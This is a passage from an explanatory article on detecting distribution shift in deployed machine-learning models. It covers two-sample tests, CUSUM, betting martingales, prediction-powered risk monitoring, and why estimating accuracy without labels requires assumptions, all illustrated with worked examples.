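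Small shifts take many pictures to detect because the test requires a larger gap for an alarm when there are few new pictures. When 100 new pictures are compared with 10,000 old ones, the test triggers an alarm only if the two curves for some class are about 17 percentage points apart. With 10,000 new pictures, a gap of 2.4 points is enough.

### Detected shifts that do no harm

A significant difference between old and new inputs doesn't mean that the system has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other. Their test detected the shift, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. The test also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as coming from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly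 further to the right, but this had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the same type, based on a model's output probabilities, on batches of 128 records from an income dataset. It raised an alarm on every batch, although the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the new records than on the old ones. The test responds to any change in the inputs, even one that does not increase the share of cases the model gets wrong.

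Larger batches make this worse, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few of the new pictures that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new, and counting how many the system gets wrong. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. However, the most unusual pictures are not a representative sample of the batch, so the error rate on them can be much higher than the overall rate.

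An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Monitoring a stream therefore requires a rule that accounts for repeated testing.

### The CUSUM rule

The classic rule of this kind is Page's CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose that a mail filter normally gets 1% of messages wrong, and the operator wants to know if the error rate rises to 3%. Each time a label arrives, the operator adds a score to a running total:

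score = ln(probability of this outcome at the new rate / probability at the old rate)

An error scores ln(0.03/0.01) = +1.10, and a correct verdict scores ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.02. The operator keeps a running total of these scores and resets it to zero if it falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h.

Because of the reset, the total can't be lower after a million correct verdicts than it was at the start, so the filter's excellent record doesn't delay the alarm. A lifetime average would barely change at first, because the old successes would far outnumber the new errors.

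While the error rate is 1%, the score averages −0.009 per message, and the total keeps returning to zero. At 3%, the score averages +0.013 and the total climbs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows that the average score is always negative before the change and positive after it, if the operator has assumed the right distributions. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily data from the new distribution can be told apart from data from the old one. Here it is

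KL = 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.01316

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to reach. Let γ be the average number of cases between false alarms that the operator wants. Setting h = ln(γ) is enough to guarantee it, according to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024). Since the total climbs by KL per case on average,

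detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL

At one false alarm per 100,000 cases, detecting the shift takes 11.51/0.01316, or roughly 875 labelled messages. They would contain about 26 errors, compared with the nine expected at the old rate.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits the statistician George Moustakides with proving that no rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM for the same rate of false alarms. The formula for the delay is less exact, because it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. In our example, the threshold of 11.5 is much stricter than necessary and would produce only about one false alarm in 20 million cases. By a standard approximation, tuning the threshold to produce one in 100,000 would reduce the delay to about 440 messages. The formula is still useful for showing how the delay depends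 on the size of the change and the tolerance for false alarms:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | One false alarm per 1,000 cases | Per 100,000 | Per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,770 cases | 2,940 | 4,120 |
| 3% | 525 | 875 | 1,225 |
| 10% | 48 | 80 | 112 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one per 100,000 cases to one per 10 million, lengthens the delay in detecting a shift by only 40%. The size of the change affects the delay much more. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives a bound on the delay that grows with the inverse square of the change in the average, so halving a small change roughly quadruples the bound.

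Detection can be almost immediate when each observation is very informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to a language model that starts making things up partway through an answer. The paper estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. That is over 250 times as much as one labelled message supplies in our example. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical delay is 1.3 tokens.

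The operator also has to choose the error rate to watch for. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 3% keeps falling back towards zero as long as the true rate stays below about 1.8%. If the filter's error rate rises by half, to 1.5%, the alarm may not go off for a very long time. An operator can run a second CUSUM designed for a smaller rise, but it will take longer to react.

### The wait for labels

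These delays are all counted in labelled cases, so how long they last depends on how fast labels arrive. If the filter handles a million messages a day and staff label a random 50 of them, collecting 875 labels takes 17.5 days. In that time, the filter makes about 350,000 more errors than it would have at the old rate. With 5,000 labels a day, the same detection takes about four hours.

Some labels don't exist until long after the system makes its decision. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. If a lender makes 100 loans a day and learns after a year which borrowers have defaulted, it will take a year and nine days after the change to collect 875 relevant labels. By then the lender will have made about 37,000 more loans with the same model. A better detector could shorten the nine days by needing fewer labels, but it would still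 have to wait a year for the first ones.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

CUSUM requires the operator to specify the error rate before and after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a method that needs neither. The operator chooses only a tolerated increase, such as five percentage points, and an acceptable probability δ of ever having a false alarm. The method then compares two limits:

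alarm if (lower limit on the current error) > (upper limit on the original error) + tolerance

The upper limit comes from an ordinary held-out test. With 10,000 test cases, a simple formula puts it 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, and sharper formulas bring it closer when errors are rare. The method recalculates the lower limit as each new label arrives, using a formula that stays valid however often the operator checks it. If a shift leaves the error within the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ, however long monitoring continues. The guarantee holds for any type of shift, even if labels arrive late or in batches.

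This method has a weakness that CUSUM avoids. When conditions keep changing, it measures "current error" as the average since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 1% for the first million labelled cases and 10% afterwards, and the operator tolerates an increase of one percentage point. The average doesn't reach 2% until 125,000 cases after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every point in time and raises the alarm when any of them does. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

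*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another way to detect harmful changes. The more a shift raises the average loss, the sooner the method is expected to detect it.

### Betting against the old distribution

Another family of methods treats monitoring as a bet that something has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with conformal test martingales. The operator gives each labelled case a strangeness score, such as the gap between a predicted number and the true one. A new case's p-value is the share of cases so far, including itself, that score at least as high as it does. A p-value of 0.1 means that only a tenth of the cases score that high. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

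An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that p-values will be low. Each new case multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, where p is the case's p-value. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. If strange cases become common, the money grows quickly. For example, 14 cases in a row with a p-value of 0.1 turn one dollar into about $111.

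A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If there has been no shift, then

P(the money ever reaches c dollars) ≤ 1/c

so an alarm at 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever going off by mistake. In practice the bettor can also bet on high p-values or not bet at all, and can change strategy in response to earlier cases.

The ordinary version reacts to any shift, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the old cases to match the new mix of inputs before calculating the p-values. A second martingale watches the inputs alone. They illustrate this with simulated sepsis patients described only by age:

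- If somewhat younger patients arrive, the second martingale notices and the method adjusts the weights. The training data already include many young patients, so no alarm follows.
- If patients arrive who are much older than those in the training data, reweighting can't compensate, and the alarm goes off.
- If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the alarm goes off although the ages have not changed. The operator can conclude that this is a concept shift.

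This diagnosis helps the operator choose among remedies, but it requires labels for the new cases. The false-alarm guarantee for the reweighted version also depends on correct weights, which the operator normally has to estimate.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Some methods replace the missing labels with estimates. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built on this work but used the system's own uncertainty, which avoids training a second model. Both approaches flag cases that are likely to be wrong. Whatever the method of flagging,

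share wrong = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

For new cases without labels, the operator can observe only the share flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that correct answers aren't flagged more often than before, except to the extent that missed errors make up for them. It follows that

share wrong now ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but right before

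Suppose that 3% of the old cases were flagged even though the system's answers were right, and that 20% of the new cases are flagged. If the share of cases flagged but right has not risen, at least 17% of the new answers are wrong. But that share can rise if the system is less sure about new cases that it still gets right, so the alarm may be false. If the system is confidently wrong, the flags don't increase and there may be no alarm.

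Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few real labels with many estimated ones. A second model predicts the correct answers for a large number of unlabelled cases, and the operator calculates the error as if those predictions were true. A small labelled sample then corrects the result:

error estimate = estimated error on unlabelled cases + (true error − estimated error on labelled cases)

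Suppose the second model's predictions imply an error rate of 6% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 4%, but the true rate is 7%, so the method adds the 3-point difference and estimates 9%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm can go off sooner. The full method also adjusts how much weight to give the predictions. It uses the same kind of alarm as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same type of guarantee.

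In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to a classifier's input pictures. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's labels-only method did so at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test.

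In another experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. The choice of second model mattered more here. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest one tested, and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

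The unlabelled cases therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second, or a third with GPT-4.1. These reductions are worthwhile, but most of the delay remained. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made all the methods slower.

### Why accuracy without labels requires an assumption

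Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs without assuming something about the shift.

Suppose half of a filter's training messages are spam. The word "offer" appears in 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail, so 60% of all messages contain it. The filter marks a message as spam if it contains the word, and is right 80% of the time. Later, the operator sees that only 36% of new messages contain "offer". These messages have no labels, and the operator can observe only whether each one contains the word.

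Two explanations fit what the operator sees. In a covariate shift, messages with the word are as likely to be spam as before, and so are messages without it. In a label shift, spam and legitimate mail each look as they did before, but spam has fallen to 10% of the mail. The word appears in 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail, so this also puts it in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% of messages.

| | Training | New mail, covariate shift | New mail, label shift |
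|---|---|---|---|
| Messages containing "offer" | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Spam among those messages | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Spam among the rest | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Filter's accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

The training data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates accuracy from them must give the same answer in both, although the true accuracy is 83% in one and 72% in the other. That estimate is off by at least 5.5 points in one of the cases. Collecting more unlabelled messages doesn't help, because it only confirms the 36%.

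An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the system's accuracy on the new inputs exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, the new inputs and the old data determine this accuracy only if they also determine p(y|x), the chance that each possible answer is correct for a given new input. Their own method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy from a confidence threshold, and they accept that it must also fail on some shifts.

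Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give a realistic example of the problem. A music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. One month the recorded activity falls. Subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database fault may have replaced some activity counts with zeros, in which case the subscribers have not changed.

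The team simulated both causes and tried two standard ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimates.

| True cause of the fall | Assume no change in performance | Method that assumes different behaviour | Method that assumes faulty records |
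|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right. But when both causes occurred together, assuming that performance had not changed gave a better estimate than either method. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the database itself so that the operator knows which cause to assume.

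### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

A label-free monitor can't detect a change in the correct answers if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Like a detector for single inputs, it calculates its signal only from the inputs and the trained model, so the signal's distribution also stays the same.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much damage can go unnoticed in this way, using models that predict from tables of data, such as bank or medical records. Their detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old labelled cases. If the model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old data.

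The detector did well on many natural shifts. The team tested it with two models, and for six of the seven harmful shifts, the better version caught at least 99% of the shifted batches while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. It gave more false alarms on harmless shifts, and in two of those seven datasets both versions flagged more than 90% of the batches. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used known shifted data to help choose one setting. When an alarm also required a drop in the model's confidence, the share of harmless batches correctly left unflagged rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%.

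The team then created a pure concept shift by reassigning the correct answers in the new batches without changing the inputs. The table shows five of the ten datasets. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost, in points | AUROC without a shift | AUROC after the concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 | 56% | 56% |
| Camelyon17 | 91.3 | 55% | 55% |
| Bank marketing | 82.7 | 61% | 60% |
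| Adult income | 64.9 | 51% | 51% |
| Covertype | 87.2 | 57% | 79% |

Across the ten datasets, the models lost between 52 and 98 points of accuracy. On nine of them, the detector's AUROC stayed within three points of its value without a shift. The exception was Covertype, where the team's method of drawing new batches had slightly changed the inputs, and the detector picked up that change. When the team changed the proportions of the answers instead, which usually changes the inputs too, the AUROC was at least 92% on seven of the ten.

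Solozobov found the same blind spot in a study of 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. Reversing the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the loans had no effect on any of four label-free monitors. Even without any artificial change, economic conditions and lending standards altered the applications so much that all four monitors gave alarms every year from 2012 onwards.

These experiments confirm what logic implies, that even a better detector can't find a concept shift without labels if the inputs don't change. Real concept shifts often change the inputs too, so a label-free monitor may detect them, but an operator can't count on that.

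### What monitoring gives an operator

The methods work best together. A two-sample test on the inputs needs no labels and can react within hours, so a shift it detects is a good reason to label more cases. Labelling a steady random sample of cases shows whether a change has reduced accuracy, and it also catches concept shifts that the input test misses. If labels take months to arrive, the operator may have to pay people to judge some cases early. This doesn't work for some questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because nobody can know the answer yet.

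The operator can detect a shift faster by labeling more cases or accepting more false alarms, but only after the shift has happened. A monitor that has raised no alarm is no better evidence about how often conditions change than any other record without a shift. For example, on the evening before the Lisbon office opens, the filter's CUSUM total will be no higher than if the office were never going to open.
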